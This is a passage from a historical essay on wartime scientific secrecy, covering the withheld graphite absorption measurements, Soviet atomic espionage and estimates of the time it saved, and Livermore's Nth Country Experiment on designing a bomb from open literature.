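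German physicists then did almost nothing with the prediction about element 94, now called plutonium. Studying the element required a cyclotron, and Germany's first sizeable one began operating only in autumn 1944. An army report of February 1942 mentioned the element only in an annex. The papers by Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley, which established that plutonium existed, were a better-kept secret because German physicists could not check the prediction themselves. But Germany never began the work that these papers would have helped.

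One paper that was not withheld shows how publication could help a rival. Rudolf Peierls wondered whether to publish his method for calculating critical mass, but he went ahead. He and Otto Frisch only later made their secret estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb needs. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explains that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the method to arrive at a critical mass of 10 kilograms. Peierls's paper was one of the most useful things a rival could have read in 1940. The Soviet work stopped after Germany invaded in June 1941, and the calculation stayed unpublished.

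### The graphite case

Of the withheld results, the American one on carbon is the most likely to have caused a real delay. A reactor can run on ordinary uranium only if it contains a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Heavy water, made with a rare heavier form of hydrogen, works well but is scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, is an ordinary industrial product, but whether it could replace heavy water depended on how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Physicists express this as a capture cross-section, the effective size of the target that each nucleus presents to a neutron. They measure carbon's in millibarns, and a smaller number is better.

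In April 1940 Herbert Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption at 3.0 millibarns. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested the best industrial graphite in Germany, made by Siemens, and calculated 7.5 ± 1 millibarns for the carbon in it. Their colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker had worked out that a reactor would work only if the figure was 7.8 or lower. Bothe concluded that carbon would hardly do. The Germans turned to heavy water from occupied Norway and never got enough of it.

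Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, likewise holds that Bothe's result forced the Germans to rely on heavy water. The reasoning is sound, though incomplete. A German physicist who trusted the American figure of 3.0 would have blamed the excess in Bothe's result on impurities and asked for cleaner graphite.

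Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the experiment. Bothe and Jensen put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks and measured the diffusion length *L*, which describes how far neutrons spread before the graphite absorbs them. The cross-section follows from

capture cross-section = 1 / (3 × *N*² × *s* × *L*²)

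where *N* is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre and *s* is the scattering cross-section, which describes how readily neutrons bounce off carbon nuclei. With *L* at about 36 centimetres and *s* at 4 barns, they got 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. They burned a sample, found that the ash accounted for 1.7, and subtracted it to get 7.5.

Bothe's result contained two errors. One was the value of *s*; the modern value, 4.93 barns, lowers the graphite's total to 7.7 millibarns. The larger error was underestimating the graphite's boron, which absorbs neutrons extremely well. Much of the boron had escaped as vapour when the graphite burned, so Bothe attributed its absorption to carbon. The Americans nearly made the same mistake. Fermi burned some graphite in the same month, found less than half the absorption he expected from its boron, and couldn't explain the shortfall. His secret figure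 of 3.0 was partly luck. It is close to the modern value for pure carbon (3.15), but the graphite he measured wasn't pure, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

Germany lacked the American measurement, but Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had predicted the same figure, 3.0 millibarns, in December 1939, and Bothe was checking his prediction. In April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found about seven atoms of boron per million in the Siemens graphite, which explained most of the discrepancy. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly; the army was distributing reports on a need-to-know basis. The army's reviewers knew about the boron by 28 February 1942 but still rejected carbon because they thought nobody could make it purer. The lack of the American figure can therefore have misled the army for 13 months at most.

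Park and colleagues think that the reviewers were right about the graphite available to them. Their corrected figures put the Siemens product well behind the American ones:

| Graphite | Capture (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon, ordinary grade | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, from Pennsylvania coke | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, purified | 4.1 | 1.4 |
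| Pure carbon | 3.2 | – |

Manufacturers make the purest graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. Siemens used American petroleum coke until the imports ended in January 1940. It then had to use worse materials, while the steel industry competed for coke of every kind. The Americans found an unusually clean coke in Pennsylvania. In May 1942 a test with the Speer graphite made from it gave a multiplication factor of 0.995, just below the minimum of 1 needed for a chain reaction. National Carbon, working under the highest wartime priority, then ran its furnaces hotter and had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. When Fermi's reactor ran on 2 December 1942, the Americans had known the secret number for more than two and a half years, but they had also needed to find a source of clean coke.

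Popp and de Klerk disagree with Park and colleagues about whether Germany could have used graphite. Popp and de Klerk argue that the decision against it was not scientifically compelling and delayed a German chain reaction by two years. They cite 1947 letters in which Siemens claimed that it could have made purer graphite, and a 1980 calculation that even Bothe's graphite would have worked in a larger reactor. Park and colleagues appear to cite the same calculation, but they conclude that the reactor would have been impractically large. They also take the Siemens claim to refer to a small quantity. The two sides mostly agree on the physics but differ about how much graphite a country short of coke could spare.

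Even a two-year delay to the reactor would not have delayed a German bomb, because Germany was not building one. Popp and de Klerk put the German project at fewer than a hundred people and a total cost of about $2 million, roughly a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's. The reactor group at Leipzig consisted of one physicist, his wife (a lawyer) and a technician. In December 1941 the army decided to concentrate on weapons that would produce results within about nine months, and it soon gave up the project.

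An early success might have changed the army's mind. Karl Wirtz, one of the German physicists, thought after the war that a good result from Harteck's 1940 experiment would have changed the course of the whole project. Harteck had borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) to use as a moderator. He would have needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide to reach a chain reaction, but the project's leaders sent him 185 kilograms. This was before Bothe's measurement, when carbon still looked possible. Since the leaders didn't give Harteck enough uranium even then, an American paper that year probably wouldn't have changed much.

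Popp and de Klerk go further and argue that the German scientists deliberately avoided progress. That is hard to prove, because the evidence would be experiments that nobody did. If it's true, Bothe's figure was a convenient excuse, and publishing the American paper would have removed that excuse without making the scientists any keener to succeed. Either way, withholding the carbon result probably delayed the German reactor work by at most a year and didn't delay a German bomb.

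The secret also affected countries other than Germany. Weart notes that British and Soviet physicists also gave carbon little attention, so the Americans may have held back an ally. The effect on the Soviet Union was small because the war had halted its fission research and spies filled many of the gaps after 1942.

### Flerov notices the silence

In 1940 Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Americans would normally have responded to such a discovery, but none did. Igor Golovin, later an assistant to the head of the Soviet project, recalled that this lack of response helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were working on a bomb (quoted by JF Ptak Science Books). Flerov then found that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded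 that there was a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own.

The missing papers couldn't tell him how to build anything, but they did suggest that the leading laboratories in the world thought the subject worth hiding. How much a reader should infer from silence depends on how likely it was anyway. Suppose that Flerov had put the chance of an American project at 20 percent, and thought silence 90 percent likely if there was one and 10 percent likely if there wasn't. Then after seeing the silence he should have put it at

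(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69 percent

If he had thought there was a 50 percent chance, instead of 10 percent, that other war work would empty the journals of fission papers anyway, the answer would have fallen to 31 percent. A censor therefore does better to reduce publication on many subjects at once, or to let some harmless papers on the sensitive subject keep appearing.

American censorship extended well beyond fission, but its existence was not secret. A wartime item in *TIME* reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one, and that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret. This evidence was available to Germans too, yet when Heisenberg heard the news of Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe that the bomb was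 atomic.

It is unclear whether Flerov's letter to Stalin would have made a difference on its own, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, published in the New York Review of Books. Soviet scientists had made such appeals before. In February 1941 the physicist Viktor Maslov wrote to the defence commissar proposing a military programme (Maslov (1941), *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). The archive calls the letter a final attempt, and it was unsuccessful.

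The Soviet government also had much better evidence than an absence of papers. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD report, in which a British government committee concluded that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. News of German work on a bomb then arrived separately. Stalin signed an order for a uranium project on 28 September 1942, five months after Flerov wrote.

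Flerov's reasoning may have helped by supporting intelligence reports that Beria distrusted, since the British could have forged documents but could hardly have stopped American journals from publishing on fission. In an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway gives more weight to the intelligence, while the Wilson Center credits both the scientists and the spies. The decision started only a small programme. In May 1945 its leaders were still asking Stalin for just 400 more people for the main laboratory, and Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority only after Hiroshima.

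## Espionage and the Soviet atomic bomb

Stalin's crash programme began with a decree of 20 August 1945 and led to a test explosion on 29 August 1949. Meanwhile, American officials and scientists repeatedly guessed how long their monopoly would last. None of the main forecasts explicitly allowed for spies, so they might suggest when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without stolen information. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects the best-known guesses, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) follows the official estimates.

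| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected | Compared with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Groves | September 1945 | About 1955 | 6 years late |
| Groves | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Late 1947 | 2 years early |
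| Vandenberg | April 1946 | By 1951 | Up to 2 years late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | 2 years late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Up to 4 years late |
| Robert Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | – |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | 3 to 20 years late, or more |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | 1 to 4 years late |
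| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | 1952 | 3 years late |

Groves allowed the Soviets three years for the science, provided they had German help and efficient administration, and at least five for the industry. He had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and of an economy that the war had wrecked. He also knew that the trust he had set up controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, a closely guarded secret. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as able as the people at Los Alamos. Bethe and Seitz listed what a country would need (a motive, scientific talent, technology, a starting point and uranium) and estimated five years. Vandenberg's estimate of two years covered working out the "atom science", but not building a bomb. Compton, Oppenheimer and Laurence offered little more than hunches.

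People with more access to secrets tended to predict that the Soviets would take longer, and the shorter estimates were more accurate. Gordin doesn't credit the physicists with better judgment, though, because the shortages that Groves predicted did slow the Soviets more than anything else. No one foresaw how far Stalin could force a ruined economy to serve one project. Few forecasters said whether they meant a first reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949.

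The CIA's analysts based their forecast mainly on uranium and the American timetable. In June 1947 they supposed that the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to a test, and the same pace would put the Soviet bomb in January 1950 at the earliest. The pace was almost exactly right, since the Soviets took 32 months, but their reactor had started in December 1946, half a year earlier than the analysts assumed. The analysts then changed their forecast to a later date, which made it less accurate.

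They did so because prewar geological surveys convinced them that the Soviet Union had too little ore, and because they believed that Western restrictions on equipment were working. By January 1947, however, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was reporting shipments of 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The shipments were enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium a month, but the analysts trusted the surveys. The last estimate before the test, a document held by the National Security Archive, gave mid-1950 as the earliest feasible date. The analysts had not heard even a rumour of the graphite that the Soviet reactors used.

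British intelligence, also reasoning from uranium supplies, forecast the first Soviet bomb for January 1951. These forecasts are poor evidence of how much espionage helped, because their errors mostly reflect bad guesses about ore and about Stalin. Taken as estimates of what the Soviet Union could do unaided, they would imply that the spies saved it between sixteen months, by the British date, and sixteen years, by Groves's.

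### What the spies passed on and what was already public

*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), prepared by congressional staff for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, ranks Klaus Fuchs as the most damaging of the spies then known. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the method of enriching uranium that the United States later used almost exclusively, and then moved to Los Alamos. From there he reported that plutonium splits spontaneously at a high rate, which is why a plutonium bomb needs implosion. Soviet physicists hadn't known this because they had no plutonium to measure. In June 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Beria received a plan of the bomb that October, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Fuchs also passed on early American ideas about a hydrogen bomb.

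Theodore Hall, at 19 the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, spied separately from Fuchs and used a different courier. Moscow could compare his reports with Fuchs's. According to Wellerstein, Fuchs and the other spies together gave the Soviets a reasonably complete understanding of how implosion was meant to work.

David Greenglass, an army machinist, worked on moulds for the bomb's explosive charges and gave a courier sketches of the moulds and of the bomb. When a Soviet official asked him for the mathematics behind the charges, he couldn't supply it. The courier later offered to visit Greenglass again, but the courier's Soviet superior said it wasn't worth the trouble.

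Two other physicists knew more about reactors. Allan Nunn May handed over uranium samples and a written report. Bruno Pontecorvo fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, a year after the test, and the committee had no proof that he had passed on anything earlier. The list of known spies may still be incomplete. In 2019 two historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Seborer, and an associate of his claimed that Seborer had handed over "the formula" for the bomb. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), the historians were still waiting for the American files on his work.

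The Smyth Report, which the American government published in August 1945, gave every government a description of the methods that the Americans had used to make uranium-235 and plutonium, but it left out implosion. Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, wrote that Soviet scientists used both secret and public information, including the Smyth Report, to choose between possible approaches. Spies told these scientists nothing new when they repeated what the report had already published, such as the fact that reactors make plutonium. After its publication, the spies' main contribution was therefore the information it omitted, including the design of the bomb and the measurements and process details behind the plants.

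### How Kurchatov and Beria used it

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, first saw the stolen reports in late 1942. He judged that very good physicists had written them and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. He told a senior official that the material made it possible "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases" (quoted in *Stalin & the Bomb*, Carnegie Quarterly's 1995 summary of Holloway's book).

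Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where the information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and they pursued them. He gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Many of the scientists assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and those who learned the truth decades later found it awkward.

Beria, who took charge of the project in late 1944, had suspected from the start that the stolen reports were a trap, and he didn't trust the scientists much more. When a physicist showed him some plutonium, Beria asked how he could be sure what it was. Told to feel its warmth, he replied that somebody could have heated it.

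Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, was allowed to see some of the intelligence material. He told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. The copied bomb suggests that a great deal of what Fuchs knew reached Moscow intact, although Time's *Problem in Security*, written when he had been in prison for a year, doubted that a theorist's abstract knowledge could have.

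Khariton's team nevertheless checked everything in Fuchs's description because they couldn't be certain it was reliable. Scientists who had never heard of Fuchs had to do the work themselves, because nobody could give them a result without explaining its origin. This secrecy used up some of the time that espionage had saved. Stolen results therefore seldom let the Soviets skip an experiment. They suggested which experiments to do and what answers to expect, which helped the Soviets avoid wrong approaches but left most of the work to be done.

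### Estimates of the time saved

Writers commonly say that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The estimate goes back at least to November 1950, when Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a magazine that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by that much. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reported his remarks, which included no calculation.

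| Author | Time saved | Whose information | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, 1950 | 1 to 2 years | Fuchs | None given |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass | Imagined the American project with the same help |
| Georgii Flerov | 1 to 2 years at most | Fuchs and other spies | A participant's judgment |
| Holloway's history, as summarised in 1995 | About 1½ to 3 years | All intelligence on the American bomb | Judgment that the bomb would otherwise have come in 1951 or 1952 |

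Only the committee explained its reasoning. It thought that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would be at least 18 months further ahead. But the wartime Americans didn't know that a bomb would work, and they built three enrichment plants because they couldn't tell which method would work best. By the end of 1945 the Soviets had Hiroshima and the published Smyth Report to guide them, so the committee's comparison credits the spies with some guidance that was public. It also counts Pontecorvo, who may have passed on nothing in time to matter. But a country with fewer specialists could have gained more from the same papers than the Americans would have.

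Flerov, the physicist who had written to Stalin in 1942, gave his figure in an interview that appears in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He added that Russian scientists still had to work everything out and make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium. He knew the project from the inside, but he also had a reason to keep the number small, since a larger one would have given his colleagues less credit. American officials in 1950 and 1951 were, if anything, tempted to give a large number. The two sides' estimates were still close, which is mildly reassuring.

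These estimates should not be counted as separate measurements that happen to agree. Dean's covers Fuchs alone, the committee's covers four people, and Holloway's dates cover everything Soviet intelligence collected about the American bomb. A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists gives "about two years, according to some estimates", so at least one later figure repeats earlier ones. Gordin's complaint that forecasts can share a number but rest on quite different reasoning applies here too.

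Wellerstein thinks it is quite difficult to estimate how much time or effort espionage saved the Soviets, because they also redid all of the work independently. The British prime minister raised a similar difficulty in June 1951, when a member of parliament asked about publishing the American report in Britain. He replied that any such account would need a view of what the Soviet Union knew, and "we cannot know" that (Hansard, 1951). Historians have since seen the Soviet files, including Kurchatov's comments on the stolen reports. The files show what he received and what he thought of it, but they can't show how long his physicists would have needed without it.

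### Uranium and the plants

The competing account starts from the Soviet Union's lack of uranium. In August 1945 its leaders didn't know where they would get the metal. They had done almost no prospecting, and they knew of only some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a mine in Czechoslovakia that could not supply much. American ore was often more than half uranium, while the Soviets had to use ore with as little as 1 or 2 percent. They didn't discover until 1946 that the mountains on the southern edge of their occupation zone in Germany held very large deposits.

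The Americans had tried to keep German uranium out of Soviet hands. They removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area about to pass to the Soviet zone, and Groves had a plant near Berlin bombed because it made uranium metal. But the physicists Khariton and Isaak Kikoin tracked down about 100 tons of oxide in Neustadt that the Americans had missed, and shipped it home. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that, according to Khariton, Kurchatov said this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

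That figure was relayed through two people, but it is more specific than the estimates for espionage because Kurchatov was judging how one shipment affected one reactor. The shipment may not have brought the bomb forward by a full year, since the larger reactor that made the plutonium needed its own uranium, much of it from the new mines, and began working only in June 1948. If the experimental reactor had started in December 1947 instead of December 1946, the engineers might have lost a full year on the larger one, or they might have made up part of it while the miners produced more uranium. Adding Kurchatov's year to the one or two years credited to the spies could also count some of the same time twice.

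Most people on the Soviet bomb project worked in mining, prospecting or construction, and the intelligence Fuchs supplied could do very little to help with mining. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, two years after the test. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 were on construction. The weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium works together employed about 100,000.

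The plants caused delays too. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. The engineers had to shut down their plutonium reactor for repairs. Holloway remembers the stoppage as lasting a year, which is hard to fit into the 14 months between the reactor's start and the test. Enrichment went worse, and the Soviets got no highly enriched uranium until 1951, even though Fuchs had known the gaseous diffusion process thoroughly.

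### Whether the design or the material came last

Spies are credited with saving the Soviet Union one or two years. This is an estimate of how much longer the Soviet bomb would have taken if American secrecy had held, and it is valid only if the stolen knowledge sped up the work that determined when the bomb would be ready. It does not measure how long secrecy actually delayed the Soviet Union, because that secrecy had already partly failed.

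It is doubtful that espionage on the bomb's design sped up the Soviet program. Los Alamos opened in spring 1943 and had a working implosion bomb a little over two years later, with no existing design to copy. The Soviet weapons laboratory opened in spring 1946 and could not use a finished design until 1949, when there was enough plutonium. At the American pace, its designers could have started from nothing and finished before then, though they might have been slower. Without Fuchs's information, they might also have planned a simpler plutonium bomb without implosion and not discovered that it would fail until they could test plutonium from their own reactor. They could have discovered this at any time from 1947, and a late discovery could have delayed them by many months.

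Even if the Soviets' implosion design had failed completely, they could probably have tested an enriched uranium bomb in 1951 or soon after, about two years later than their actual test. Enriched uranium works in a simpler kind of bomb, which Holloway says the Soviets would have built first if they'd had the material. This limit on the delay is only rough, because the enrichment plants also drew on information from Fuchs.

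Knowledge of how to produce plutonium was more likely to affect the date of the first Soviet bomb, but Fuchs, the Soviets' best spy, could provide the least information about it. The congressional committee noted that his knowledge of production was mainly about uranium-235, which left a broad gap on reactors unless May or Pontecorvo filled it. The Soviets ran their first reactor four years after the Americans and tested their first bomb four years and one month after them, so they gained no ground between the two steps despite having a description of the finished bomb. Espionage may have made up for a weaker economy during that period, or it may have made little difference to the date. The timetable fits either explanation, so espionage could have saved the Soviets two years or only a few months.

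## Whether a bomb can be designed from open literature

Fuchs's description of the bomb saved the Soviet Union little time if competent physicists could have worked out a design without it. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether they could. The name reflects officials' fear that an unknown number of countries would follow the first four nuclear powers. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes secret government records, released a second Livermore report on the experiment in January 2025, with most of the technical content still blacked out.

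### The rules and the recruits

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reproduces the experiment's operating rules. The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few well trained people" could, with modest effort and no classified information, design a credible nuclear explosive. The explosion had to be militarily significant, but the only definition given was that a few such bombs should noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations. The designers could use any unclassified source as long as they recorded it. They could also assume that somebody would make any material into any shape they asked for, so they did not have to deal with manufacturing.

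David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden had all received their doctorates in 1964, for work on radioactive decay, solids under pressure and liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden, an army officer, could not remember having heard of implosion. Before his interview in Washington for the Livermore post, he tried to recall everything he knew about nuclear physics, and he found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew. All three needed clearances because their design would be classified as soon as it existed, but they still had to avoid existing classified information.

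A committee of Livermore staff acted as the imaginary country's support teams. When the designers wanted an experiment or a long calculation, they described it to the committee, which sent back a result based on unclassified techniques. All discussion of the design had to be in writing. According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", the kind of leak from which Kistemaker had learned that he was right about his calutron. The committee volunteered nothing. James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the technical questions, compared this to confirming that a road goes to Boston without telling the driver that he is heading the other way.

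The isolation was good but not perfect, since the designers had offices inside a weapons laboratory. They kept a list of possible leaks. Once, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that had gone out before they were declassified, and the designers concluded that the seminar's subject must matter to the laboratory.

Dobson and Pipkorn started in May 1964, officially half-time, on a project planned to last a year. Selden joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The team had a complete early design by December 1965 and submitted the final one a year later. They repeatedly thought they were a month or two from finishing, and said they would have submitted the early design if they had known how long the rest would take. The whole project took about three person-years. The designers estimated that the final report alone took half a person-year, and Frank later said that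 almost half of the total had gone into reports and other paperwork.

A real programme might have been quicker. Having to put requests in writing slowed the designers, who worried over the wording and put off questions that might make them look foolish. They also had no wider group of colleagues to argue with, and they chose the harder of the two known kinds of bomb. Their imaginary budget covered enriched uranium or plutonium but not both, and they picked plutonium, which requires implosion, partly because they found the problem more appealing. They thought they could have finished a uranium bomb much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, remarked that a government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

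### Whether the design would have worked

In April 1967 the laboratory "tested" the design by calculation. The committee held a small party, with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argued that people were wrong to cite the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design. Censors had removed every passage that would settle whether the bomb designed in the experiment would have worked. In the text that remained, Eby and Germain wrote that Livermore's detailed calculations disagreed with two of the designers' numbers, and that confidence in the expected yield (the energy of the explosion) seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein's hunch was that the bomb, if it had worked at all, would have produced a few kilotons at most, compared with roughly 15 for the Hiroshima bomb.

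The only favourable verdict he could find was one that Dobson recalled to a journalist decades later. Dobson said that Frank had taken the designers aside after their last briefing and told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Dobson's memory may not be exact, because according to the laboratory's own reports, the designers received their test results in April 1967, before the briefings began.

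The report released in 2025 is better evidence. In it, Frank tells his audience that the experiment used only unclassified sources and succeeded, and that both facts are unclassified. The National Security Archive also published a State Department notice that describes the design as workable, though the department was presumably repeating what people at Livermore had told it. Frank's statement doesn't contradict the reviewers, since a bomb can explode with great force and still not perform as its designers predicted. Livermore's verdict was also based on a calculation, and the yield is still secret. It seems likely that the design would have worked as a crude bomb and that its designers did not know how powerful it would be.

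They considered their fission design credible without a test, but for a hydrogen bomb they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". They added that further study might change their minds, because they understood thermonuclear weapons about as well as they had understood fission weapons early in the experiment.

### What three person-years left out

When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have designed the bomb, Frank suggested not. Livermore was strict in hiring physicists and stricter with postdoctoral researchers, and Frank put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. That group is select but not tiny, and a government that wanted a bomb would choose its designers for their ability.

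The designers also had Livermore's computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Wartime Los Alamos had more people, some of the best physicists in the world and a war to motivate them, but its scientists lacked that certainty and the twenty years of open literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors that appeared after 1945. By 1960, three scientists writing a report for the National Planning Association, a private research group, had reached the first of the three levels of understanding that Livermore's designers went through. The experiment therefore tested how well secrecy protected bomb design in the mid-1960s, when much more had been published than a Soviet physicist could have read in 1946.

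The largest omission was everything outside the design. C. R. Henry of Livermore estimated what the imaginary country would have to build:

| Item | Size | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor, with uranium and plutonium processing plants | 200 megawatts | About $60 million |
| Running the reactor and plants | Several hundred people and 100 tons of uranium a year | About $10 million a year |
| Weapons factory for 5 to 10 bombs a year | About 10 buildings and 400 staff | Censored |

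Henry called the reactor figure minimal and based it on the prices of commercial power reactors and on American experience of making plutonium. The factory would be cheap, with wooden glove boxes instead of stainless steel ones where possible, and would not follow American safety practice in every detail. Even so, its 400 staff would work as many hours in about three days as the entire design project took.

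He did not estimate how long the plants would take to build, which matters more for delay than their price. But he expected plutonium production to limit the pace so much that the weapons factory would usually need only one shift a day. On that assumption, the design could be finished before the plutonium was ready, and secrecy about it would delay such a country only if it held up the design past that point.

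### The case for tacit knowledge

Livermore's rule that any part could be had in any shape removed the work that MacKenzie and Spinardi consider hardest. In their 1995 paper, reprinted with light editing in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they argue that documents are not enough to make a bomb because much of the necessary skill is tacit. They were interested in disarmament, and argued that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the skill might die with the people who had it, and a later government would have to reinvent the weapons rather than copy them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. If the argument is right, it also applies to a rival that has the leader's papers but none of its people.

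Their first evidence is that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the job. According to a story that The Independent also carried, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. It had expected to get a suitable gun for the uranium bomb from the army or navy, but ended up designing most of it. There was so little plutonium that the laboratory hired an entomologist, because biologists were used to handling very small samples.

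The Nth Country Experiment, in which three inexperienced physicists did something similar, makes Oppenheimer's estimate of the theory more plausible. The other 3,000 people were mostly solving engineering problems, which Livermore's rules for the experiment treated as solved.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. By then the designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but they still did not rely on the programs alone. One said that the programs explained 95 percent of what happened at best, and sometimes only half. A prediction was "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. For the rest, designers used judgment, which they learned by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing their own predictions fail. A newcomer needed about five years to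 become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook and had given up.

Manufacturing also required judgment. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system about nicked or scratched parts, and had to decide which flaws mattered. People who worked on production said that no specification had ever been complete enough to guarantee an identical copy.

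MacKenzie and Spinardi point out two weaknesses in this testimony. The first is that many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to say that computers could not replace tests and experience. However, the minority who supported a ban agreed that judgment was important, and so did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. The second weakness is more serious when judging what a rival could do. Most of the people interviewed had spent their careers on compact modern weapons with little margin for error, but one source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that much of the physics of nuclear weapons is "quite forgiving". A country that wants one large, crude bomb may need much less judgment than a laboratory trying to lighten a missile warhead.

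### How long each programme took

If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been much quicker than the first. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates to test this. The dates for Israel and South Africa are for a first weapon rather than a first test, since neither had openly tested one.

| Country | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy a design |
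|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | Apparently not |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |
| Israel | About 1957? | About 1968? | 11? | Unknown | Unknown |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unknown | Unknown |

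No other country built a bomb faster than the Americans, who had started without knowing that one was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as a sign that each country had to reinvent much of the work.

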